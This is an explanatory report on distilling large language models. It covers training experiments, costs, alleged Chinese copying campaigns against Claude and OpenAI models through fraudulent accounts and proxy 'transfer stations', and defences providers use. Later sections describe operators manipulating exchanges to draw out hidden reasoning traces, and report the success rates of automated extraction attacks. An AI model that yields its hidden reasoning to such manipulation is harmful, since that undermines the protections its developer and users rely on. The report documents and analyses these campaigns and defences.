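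Part of the improvement had nothing to do with the teacher. When the student was about to end its reasoning, Muennighoff and colleagues could add the word "Wait" to its text to make it continue, which raised its AIME score from 50% to 57% without further training. The student also had a head start because they used the "Instruct" version of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Instruct versions have typically been through reinforcement learning as well.

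Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, removed that advantage by starting from the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. They had R1 write one solution to each of the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and kept the roughly 15% that were wrong. They compared the student trained on these solutions with three models that other groups had made from the same base by reinforcement learning alone, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems.

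On the 2024 AIME, the base model scored 16.8%, the three reinforcement-learning models scored 27.3%, 41.9% and 50.6%, and the student scored 61.2%. On the 2025 exam, the base model scored 8.3%, the best of the three reinforcement-learning models scored 33.3%, and the student scored about 50%. The 2025 result is more convincing because Alibaba released the base model before that exam, so its training data could not have included the questions.

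Training the student also took much less computing. It needed at most 16 graphics processors (GPUs) for under three hours, or fewer than 48 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning on a model of this size typically takes more than 64 GPUs for over 48 hours, or more than 3,000 GPU-hours. The student's figure excludes the computing R1 used to write the solutions and all the computing used to make R1. An API customer would pay for the solutions but would pay almost nothing towards making the teacher.

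Some of the gain may come only from learning to give answers in the expected form. The base model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 16.8% to 4.7% when the researchers put the questions to it in a different format, so a base model can fail simply because it doesn't present its answer as expected. Fine-tuning on almost any well-organised solutions would fix that. The comparison with the other three models is less open to this objection, since each had been trained to give answers in a particular format. For one of them, that training used only problems with whole-number answers, and on an easier mathematics test the model sometimes turned a correct fraction into a whole number.

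*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026), a peer-reviewed version of the study, describes the data as fewer than 920 examples and makes the same argument.

### What the student learns from so little

A thousand solutions can't contain much mathematics that a base model hasn't already seen in its training text. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason is latent in the base model's weights. On this view, the student learns from the examples how to use what it already knows.

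Hu and colleagues counted words to find out what had changed. R1 and the student often wrote "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The base model and the reinforcement-learning models almost never did, and they usually chose a method at the start and followed it step by step. The student would try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. When the researchers blocked the student from using a list of such words, its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 61.2% to 50.3%, about the same as the best reinforcement-learning model. In some solutions it expressed the same doubts in Chinese instead. Copying R1's vocabulary alone would not produce that behaviour, so the student had probably learned to check its work.

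This may also explain why examples helped a small model more than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time. If the model almost never stops to reconsider, there are few successful cases to strengthen. A few hundred examples can introduce the habit directly.

Students can learn even from solutions that end in the wrong answer. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compares students fine-tuned on traces with correct final answers to students fine-tuned on traces with incorrect ones. The second group remained competitive across several students and teachers. A solution with one arithmetic slip may still contain 50 sound steps for the student to learn from. This makes filtering out wrong answers less important than it first appears, at least for mathematics.

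### The value of seeing the reasoning

If students mainly learn a way of working, they should learn more when they can see the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) tested this with a student trained to complete tasks on websites, such as finding a product and putting it in a basket. The student succeeded on 41.5% of tasks when its training data included the teacher's reasoning before each action, and on 33.6% without it. Even without the reasoning, the student could see every click and every word the teacher typed, which show most of the method. An API customer always sees these actions because the customer's own software has to carry them out. The reasoning probably matters more for contest problems, where a bare answer shows none of the method.

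Cutting the reasoning short did more harm than removing it. Students trained on only the first 500 characters of each block of reasoning succeeded on 31.0% of tasks, and those trained on the first 250 succeeded on 26.8%, perhaps because they learned to stop mid-thought. When the researchers let the teacher think for longer, the student's success rate fell to 24.4%. They suspect that the teacher did more of its thinking out of sight and wrote shorter visible summaries.

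The reasoning also has to be a real search for the answer. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two versions of the student Qwen3-8B, one trained on reasoning written without knowledge of the answer and the other on reasoning written with the answer in view. On 60 AIME problems the first averaged 71.7% and the second 44.4%, with a gap of 26 to 29 points in each of three training runs. In a matched set of 935 problems, reasoning written with the answer in view typically mentioned it about 30% of the way through, compared with 59% for the other kind. Reasoning written toward a known answer reads like a justification and contains less of the trial and error that the student needs. It was also shorter, which may account for some of the difference in scores.

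When a developer hides its model's reasoning traces, a customer probably can't fully replace them by having another model explain how to reach the answers.

### Where the student's own model sets the limit

The experiments with 1,000 examples all started from a model already trained on trillions of words, an expensive stage that distillation did not supply. DeepSeek's own attempts show how much that stage matters. When it first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method began to work well with models of 32 billion weights and above, though a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics later reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for its ordinary fine-tuned version.

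Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek publish their base models, so a developer with little money can make a good small model by distillation without training a base model itself. But a company that wants to compete at the frontier needs a base model as good as those of the leading laboratories, which don't sell theirs.

The student's computing power matters more as the student gets larger. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give scores for each stage of R1's training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. After fine-tuning on the few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, an early version scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. R1-Zero, which had no examples, scored 77.9%.

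Reinforcement learning alone did much better than a few thousand examples alone for DeepSeek's large model, but worse than examples alone for the 32-billion-parameter model. The two comparisons don't match exactly, because the small students were trained on 800,000 samples. Still, they suggest that studies of small students overstate what distillation would do for a company already training models of R1's size. Such a company has a base model that can find good methods by itself, and its main cost is the computing for reinforcement learning, though distillation would still save it time at the start.

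### Narrow skills and broad ones

Most of these experiments measure mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answers and the best models write out their method clearly. A rival would want much more from a frontier model, including the ability to carry out long projects, use unfamiliar software, judge evidence and avoid mistakes over days of work.

Some benefits spread beyond the subject of the examples. Hu and colleagues' student was trained only on contest mathematics, yet its score on MMLU-Pro, a test that includes law, economics and psychology, rose from 52.3% to 75.1%. The best of the reinforcement-learning models scored 70.9%. The student can't have learned any law from AIME problems, so it must have made better use of what the base model already knew. Distillation and reinforcement learning seem to have produced much the same benefit, which is probably limited by that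 knowledge.

Copying broad ability means distilling one field at a time, with new questions and checks for each. Lambert's Interconnects post calls the benefits "very jagged". He thinks data from the leading model can produce massive improvements in an area where a laboratory has not yet built its own training pipeline, but he also describes cases where a particular teacher model's answers unexpectedly made the student model worse. A customer can't predict which will happen and has to pay for experiments to find out.

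The choice of questions also limits what a laboratory can copy. It can collect answers on topics it has thought of, but outsiders may not have noticed some of a frontier model's abilities. If the teacher model is unusually good at diagnosing faults in chemical plants but no customer asks about chemical plants, rivals won't copy that skill.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Imitation alone trains a student only to match its teacher. The probability loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so a perfect student would make the same mistakes equally often. Most students do worse than their teachers. On Codeforces, which rates skill in programming contests, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student had a rating of 1,691, compared with 2,029 for its teacher, R1.

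A student can still surpass its teacher if its developer adds something the teacher's typical answer lacks. The simplest way is to filter the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem 40% of the time, and a developer asks for 10 solutions to each problem and keeps only the correct ones. The student then learns only from correct solutions and could end up solving more than 40%. A developer can also combine teachers, taking programming from one and writing from another, or continue with reinforcement learning after distillation. Hu and colleagues believe that distilled models are better suited to further reinforcement learning because they try a greater variety of approaches, but they didn't test this.

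A student model can also close a gap with its teacher by using more computing when it answers. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter student scored 70.0% on the 2024 AIME when it answered each question once. When it answered each question 64 times and took the most common answer, it scored 86.7% (26 of 30 questions), the same as R1 with majority voting. A tie on so short a test is weak evidence that the two models are equal.

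In Lambert's example of Claude Sonnet overtaking Opus, a lab distilled from its own unreleased models. An outside company can normally use only released models, and while it collects answers and trains on them, the developer is working on the next model. The outside company's model could therefore surpass the one it learned from and still trail the developer's latest.

### What the answers would cost

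Buying the answers is cheap by the standards of AI development. Anthropic's accusation in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges with its models. If we assume that each exchange produced 3,000 tokens of output and that the customer paid $25 per million tokens, the total would be 48 billion tokens and cost $1.2 million.

The cost depends heavily on the length of each exchange. Lambert assumes between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens per exchange. R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on the 2024 mathematics contests, which gives a rough size for the smaller datasets. The table applies the same assumed price to each dataset.

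| Purchase | Output tokens | Cost at $25 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 920 reasoning traces | 8 million | $200 |
| 800,000 reasoning traces | 7 billion | $176,000 |
| 16 million exchanges of 3,000 tokens | 48 billion | $1.2 million |
| 16 million exchanges of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens | 160 to 400 billion | $4 million to $10 million |

For comparison, Lambert says that the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, came to 20 billion tokens, and that a dataset ten times as large would be reasonable. Even the lowest estimate for 16 million exchanges is more than twice the size of Olmo 3's dataset, but the customer probably would not keep everything. Many customers use a strong model to clean or grade existing data, and only a few of the many tokens purchased for that work may go into training.

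The calculation also leaves out the cost of input, the text the customer sends. In long tasks such as fixing software, each request usually repeats the history of the work so far, so the input can be much longer than the output. If every exchange included 20,000 input tokens at an assumed $5 per million, the input would add $1.6 million, more than the cost of the output in the first estimate. But providers often discount repeated input, and resellers may charge different prices.

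The largest costs left out are those of using the answers. The customer needs engineers to choose questions and filter replies, computing power for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and money for failed experiments. It also needs a base model. DeepSeek says the final training run of its V3 model alone cost $5.6 million, several times the $1.2 million.

Unlike these other costs, an API bill has the advantage that the customer pays as it goes. Lambert points out that building a large cluster of chips takes a big financial commitment in advance, and that a Chinese laboratory with money but too few chips can use a foreign API to benefit from computing it can't buy. For such a laboratory, getting round the chip shortage matters more than the price of the tokens.

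## How large have the copying campaigns been, and how much of Chinese progress do they explain?

Anthropic has attributed more than 45 million exchanges (a query and its reply) with its Claude models to Chinese firms. Nobody outside the company has checked that count, and it doesn't measure how much the firms gained from the replies. Anthropic and American officials think the firms gained a great deal. Several people who build or invest in models think distillation was a fairly small cause of Chinese progress.

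### The reported campaigns

Anthropic published its first figures in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It reported that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so none of the three could have become a customer openly.

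Anthropic also explained how it linked the accounts to the companies, which OpenAI never did publicly for DeepSeek. It compared IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own services. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic didn't publish these records, so readers have to trust its account, but an honest mistake seems unlikely if the matches were this specific.

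In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic described a larger campaign by operators it linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Business Today's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of largest ever attempt to extract Claude AI capabilities* (2026) reported that it ran from 22 April to 5 June. Eastland's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model* reported that Alibaba had no comment. Avcioglu's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (2026) listed the skills the operators sought.

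The American security agencies' September advisory covered six Chinese firms but gave only a combined total of "billions of tokens" across "millions of exchanges", with no count of exchanges for each firm. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a smaller operation aimed at the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. OpenAI tied a core group of the users to people associated with Moonshot but could not tell whether all of them worked together, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. The peak figures for that operation and for another that Anthropic described in September come from Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

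Many of the skills in the table are agentic, meaning the model works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or code editor.

| Firm | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | What it sought | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies on censored topics | Anthropic |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Anthropic |
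| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given | Agentic coding, use and coordination of tools | Anthropic |
| Operators linked to Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning, planning of long tasks | Anthropic, according to Business Today |
| Moonshot | Since at least mid-2025 | Not given | Not given | Software engineering, mathematics, data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | NSA, CISA and FBI |
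| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Not given | Not given | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, images and characters | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Not given | Not given | Reasoning traces, software engineering | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Not given | Not given | Coding and agentic skills | NSA, CISA and FBI |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | "Billions of tokens" | Not given | Answers from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | NSA, CISA and FBI |
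| People associated with Moonshot, perhaps among others | July 2026 | 16,000 requests on the two busiest days | Over 4,000 on those days | Hidden reasoning | OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware |
| Moonshot | Ten days | Almost 300,000 requests | 5,380 | Claude's reasoning traces | Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware |

Some rows may describe the same events. For example, the MiniMax campaign that the agencies date to late 2025 could be the one Anthropic reported in February.

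SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* puts the total for Claude at 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP is a Washington think tank that wants to protect the American lead. Its total uses Anthropic's rounded figure of "over 16 million" for February, and adding the minimum for each firm instead gives 45.35 million. SCSP labels all of these numbers as allegations from the provider that nobody has independently verified.

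The traffic could look ordinary when spread over so many accounts. The Alibaba-linked operators made about 640,000 exchanges a day, or 26 per account, which a programmer working with Claude could reach in a morning. Anthropic says it recognises a campaign by repetition. For example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning is harmless, but Anthropic saw variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

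### Transfer stations

The firms gained access through intermediaries. The agencies describe a grey market of proxies, called transfer stations, that help Chinese companies get around regional blocks and make their requests hard to trace. As with the routers in OpenAI's letter of February 2026, the model's developer sees only the intermediary's account. Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

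The agencies add that Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The firms may therefore have paid much less for the models' answers than they would have at API prices.

Transfer stations also make the counts less reliable. Many of their customers may be programmers who prefer Claude to the models they can buy locally, and SCSP notes that a relay's presence doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling. If Anthropic attributed these programmers' exchanges to the laboratories, its count is too high. But the true figure could also be higher, because Anthropic would have missed any laboratory whose requests blended in well enough.

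### What the laboratories asked Claude for

The content of the requests is better evidence of the laboratories' intentions than the number of requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's staff gave Claude answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. These traces may have been poor training material, because in the experiment with Qwen3-8B, traces written with the answer already known taught the student model much less than traces of a genuine search. DeepSeek's staff also had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which resembles what OpenAI had accused them of doing with its models. Other requests asked for safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects, which would not help close the gap with American laboratories.

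Anthropic learned the most about MiniMax's campaign because it detected the campaign while MiniMax was still training the model the data was meant for. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

This suggests that MiniMax had automated the work well enough to change teachers in a day and thought the newest model's answers were worth more. But ordinary customers also switch when a better model comes out. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development. Such traffic might have moved just as quickly. Anthropic's stronger evidence is that the timing of the requests matched MiniMax's public product plans. It is unclear from either fact how much Claude's answers improved the finished model.

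### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, and within a week the White House had accused the company of building it by theft. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. On several benchmarks, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the American flagships, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

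Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 through an internal platform that could switch quickly between several ways of reaching American models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quoted a sarcastic reply from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July, and wrote, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS".

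Some customers must have had Fable earlier, by 12 June, because Business Today reports that the Commerce Department restricted it that day and Anthropic then switched it off for everyone. That gives Moonshot a little more time, but still far too little to have built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, since the first stage of training such a large model usually takes months.

Xian's reply doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Fine-tuning comes near the end of training and takes much less time, so Moonshot could have added some thousands of Fable's answers in the last weeks. The agencies wrote in their September advisory that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3, but gave no amount or date. Their list of 18 models that Moonshot used also includes older versions of Claude, which had been on sale long enough to help at every stage, and GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's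 open models.

K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. A screenshot of this spread online, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the model did so in a significant share of replies. K3 could have picked up the name from conversations that people had posted on the web, just as DeepSeek's model could have picked up the name ChatGPT.

A team led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences tried to measure this habit by getting several Chinese models to drop the identities their developers had given them, then scoring how readily each claimed a foreign origin. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek's V3 said OpenAI had made it. Both scored near the top of the scale. The method can't distinguish a laboratory that bought another model's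 answers from one that trained on web data full of them.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export rules restrict in China, and of using such chips in Thailand, probably for training. If he is right, these chips may explain some of K3's quality, and copying would explain less.

The clearest evidence that people at Moonshot were trying to extract hidden reasoning comes too late to explain K3. OpenAI saw a low volume of attempts from 1 July and a peak on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after K3's release. It added that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. Moonshot denied in July that it had made K3 by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had copied from his company.

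### Distillation in Chinese industry

American accusations concern a few leading laboratories, but a Reuters review of Chinese documents also found distillation at universities and ordinary companies. According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carried the review, Alibaba researchers described in April 2025 how they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the replies, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, used plans written by GPT-4o to train a smaller model to organise groups of AI agents working together on programming problems.

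The review also describes a policy package on AI in manufacturing that eight government agencies published in January 2026. The package supports distillation for industrial uses, such as shrinking a large model until it can run cheaply in a factory, but it doesn't tell companies to distil American models. Some Chinese developers have recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its answers, which suggests that the official position is unclear even to them.

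Reuters found good evidence of how widely Chinese developers use distillation. But most of its examples are small models trained on the outputs of older American ones, so they reveal little about how Moonshot or DeepSeek reached the frontier. The published evidence is also out of date. Cheung estimates that Chinese journal articles appear one to two years after the experiments they describe.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the American Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

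### American use of Chinese models

The Chinese Commerce Ministry rejected the September advisory and replied that American developers distil Chinese models too. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, found some support for this in a series of recently launched products that prominent American developers built on Chinese open models.

Building on an open model is easier to defend than what Anthropic alleges. An American company that downloads Kimi K3's weights and adapts them for its customers is using something Moonshot chose to publish, and it doesn't need false accounts to do so. In its reply, the ministry answered the charge that distillation is an unusual or improper technique, but not the charge that Chinese firms lied to get access.

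Borrowing in both directions also makes it harder to estimate what Chinese firms gained. American developers benefit too when they learn from DeepSeek's published methods or adapt a Chinese model, so distillation changes the lead only by the difference between the two sides' gains. American laboratories probably gain less, since their own models are usually stronger than Chinese ones.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

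The research institute Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. SCSP's report uses it to compare the best American and Chinese models. The first three gaps below are SCSP's approximate readings from a chart, and the last comes from the scores of two named models.

| Date | Gap in index points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 |
| January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 | About 3 |
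| November 2025 | About 9 |
| July 2026, Claude Fable 5 (163) against Kimi K3 (158) | 5 |

The best American score rose from about 142 in January 2025 to 163 with Fable 5, or 21 points in about 18 months. At that pace, 5 points is a little over four months of progress. K3 came out some weeks after Fable, so its lag on this index was probably four to five months. Scores rise in jumps, so this estimate is rough.

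Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) made a similar comparison for open models, many of which are Chinese, and found that they had stayed a roughly constant distance behind the frontier.

These numbers don't fit easily with the idea that recorded distillation caused most of the catch-up. The gap narrowed by about 23 points between September 2023 and January 2025, but the agencies date the campaigns only from "at least late 2024". The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while DeepSeek and Moonshot were distilling at full scale, according to the agencies.

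An advocate of the agencies' view can reply that Chinese laboratories may have copied before anyone noticed. Reuters found Chinese researchers using answers from o1 in November 2024. The advocate can also argue that the gap might have grown much more in 2025 without distillation.

### Who says distillation matters most, and who disagrees

Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of the three laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. This claim also helps it defend restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which it has long supported, because opponents can cite strong Chinese models as proof that the restrictions don't work. Anthropic also argued that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. Anthropic could be right, but it published no estimate of how much weaker the Chinese models would be without Claude, and it has a commercial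 interest in stopping rivals from copying its product.

The agencies went further and called distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company that goes to such trouble clearly values the answers, but it may spend far more on its own research, and the agencies didn't compare the two efforts. Their job is to warn American companies about threats, so they have little reason to understate one.

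An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The official was familiar with the talks in Chengdu, where American negotiators had raised the practice with Chinese regulators, and a larger effect would strengthen the American complaint. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese developers would prefer that explanation, and Reuters didn't name either person.

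Lambert's estimate falls between these positions. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to noticeably affect its next model, and thinks a small team probably made them without most of the company knowing. He takes the Moonshot and MiniMax traffic more seriously, and estimates that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. He still wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in what those laboratories can do.

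Lambert builds open models and relies on synthetic data, so he would lose from a crackdown on the practice. He also wrote in February, before the Alibaba letter and K3. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as he assumed, the Alibaba-linked operators alone would have collected 290 to 720 billion tokens.

The investor Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, thinks they distil mainly because they lack good data. American laboratories buy worked examples from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to produce them. Xu found no comparable industry in China, and one team there told him the local suppliers it had tried were poor. He argued in his newsletter, Interconnected, that independent laboratories such as Moonshot therefore need distillation more than those inside large technology companies, which can use data from their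 other businesses.

Xu cited as support the fact that Anthropic had not caught any of the big companies, but that argument no longer holds because Anthropic has since accused Alibaba. Alibaba seems to have wanted the answers at least as much as MiniMax did, though it may still need them less.

Cheung, a China specialist at the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, is highly critical of Chinese distillation. He calls it "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, yet concludes that its role is "not decisive". Both can be true if a lab needs distilled answers to keep pace but also needs chips, good engineers and a strong base model of its own.

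### Why the figures can't settle the question

The published evidence doesn't show how much of China's progress comes from distillation, because it doesn't show what the same laboratories would have built without it.

The number of tokens collected is a poor guide to how much a laboratory gained, because a token's value depends on what the laboratory already has. Epoch AI calculated that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Yet the small student models in the open experiments improved greatly with about a thousand solutions. A thousand well-chosen examples of a skill that a model lacks could therefore help it more than a million examples of a skill it already has. The count of exchanges also includes replies that the laboratory threw away, and probably some that its staff used only to write their own software.

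A short delay between an American release and a similar Chinese one is also hard to interpret. Distillation would produce it, but so would the announcement itself, because developers who know that an approach works can focus on it without first testing others. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's o1, after which several laboratories built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less computing. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how much a laboratory can achieve this way without any of the teacher model's answers.

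The steady lag has at least three explanations. Laboratories that distil learn only from existing models, then need time to train and release their own, so they would tend to stay a few months behind. Laboratories that read American papers and rebuild the methods would trail by a similar interval. Epoch AI prefers a third explanation, that the gap in ability has held steady because the overall gap in computing between the two countries hasn't changed much.

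Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable Chinese models are. Lambert says Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently, which makes them look a little closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do better on the tests their developers targeted than on other tasks. For example, a laboratory that collects a million programming answers could match Fable on coding tests, and so appear to close the gap on the index, while its model remains much worse at managing a month-long project.

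### An estimate from computing power

Epoch AI asked how a laboratory with far fewer chips can stay close to the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.AI, combined. All else equal, a gap that size should leave the two Chinese laboratories far behind.

Epoch AI considered three ways a poorer laboratory could narrow the gap with a richer one. The poorer laboratory could invent better methods, copy other laboratories' methods, or train on the outputs of their models (distillation). Each works only if it helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one. Epoch AI doubts that inventing methods does, because testing them takes a lot of computing and the richest laboratories can also pay for the best researchers. Richer laboratories can copy methods too. Distillation mostly helps the laboratory that is behind, so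 Epoch AI found it the most convincing of the three.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into the Qwen models, the distilled models needed several times less computing in the first stage of training to reach a given score on hard science questions, and at least a hundred times less on mathematics. Benchmarks differ too much for any one to represent a whole model, so Epoch AI looked for broader cases. Olmo 3, the open model that Lambert worked on, beat the best open models of its size after training on six times fewer tokens, but distillation was only part of its method. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from GPT-5, is probably several times smaller, yet people who compared the two preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time.

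Epoch AI guessed from these cases that distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it. Epoch called this a weak guess. If the saving were threefold, for example, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's computing power would perform like one with about a third.

To convert this into months, suppose that a leading laboratory quadruples its computing every year. A threefold saving would then be worth about nine and a half months of growth. Added to K3's present lag of four to five months, that would put Moonshot more than a year behind without distillation. On these assumptions, distillation would account for most of the difference between a lead of over a year and one of a few months, which is closer to the American official's view than to Lambert's.

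This figure is probably too high. It treats all computing as interchangeable, although a laboratory still has to run reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts, which Epoch AI also lists as a limit on distillation. It also assumes that the laboratory would not have replaced the missing answers in another way. Xu thinks a cut-off would be a temporary setback, because a company that pays experts to write training data is much easier to create than a factory for advanced chips. The replacement would cost more and take time, so the laboratories would lose months at first and less time later.

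Distillation may also harm those who rely on it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who trained a model on answers from o1 warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others to make the next breakthrough. On similar reasoning, Xu suggested that an American government that wants to keep China behind might do better to let some distillation continue.

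## Can a provider serve a model and stop it being copied?

A provider can slow copying and make the copied material worse, but nobody has publicly demonstrated a defence that stops it. Copying is hard to stop mainly because a useful answer to a customer is also a useful training example. Jiang (2026) tested nine defences in *DistillGuard* and traced most of their failures to this overlap.

A provider can rarely identify a copier from a single query, but it can check who its customers are, look for patterns across many queries, withhold or alter part of each answer, or mark its text in a way it can later recognise in another company's model.

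### Hiding the reasoning

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the full trace. OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the raw trace for misbehaviour. Anthropic later also began summarising the reasoning of its Claude 4 models, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026). Many providers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which APIs once offered widely.

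OpenAI now discusses copying more directly in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which explains that traces can contain information missing from the final answer, making them especially valuable for training. It also warns that a student could learn skills useful for cyberattacks from a teacher's harmless programming answers, and that the student's developer might release it without the teacher's safeguards.

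Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't prevent users from persuading the model to repeat it. OpenAI says the people behind the campaign that began in July 2026 drew the reasoning out by manipulating their exchanges with its models. They did not break its encryption or access its stored conversations. OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and tested them with automated attackers that tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. It reports that these attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

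That is a large improvement if it holds outside the laboratory. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests on the campaign's two busiest days, which would have given the operators about 8,600 traces at the old rate and 32 at the new one. The s1 student needed 1,000. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and real copiers may find methods that its automated attackers did not.

Jiang measured how much worse a student model performs when it cannot see the teacher's working. The teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 questions in mathematics, programming and general tasks. Jiang applied one defence at a time to the answers, trained a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each altered set, and compared these students on competition mathematics, programming problems and conversation. Jiang assumed the simplest possible copier, who asks each question once and trains on every reply without checking it. The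 last column of the table shows what an honest customer would lose.

| Defence | Student's mathematics (%) | Student's programming (%) | Student's conversation (out of 10) | Fall in the teacher's own mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | None |
| Heaviest rewording by another model | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 7.9% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 23.5% |
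| Replies cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 13.0% |
| Working removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 83.9% |

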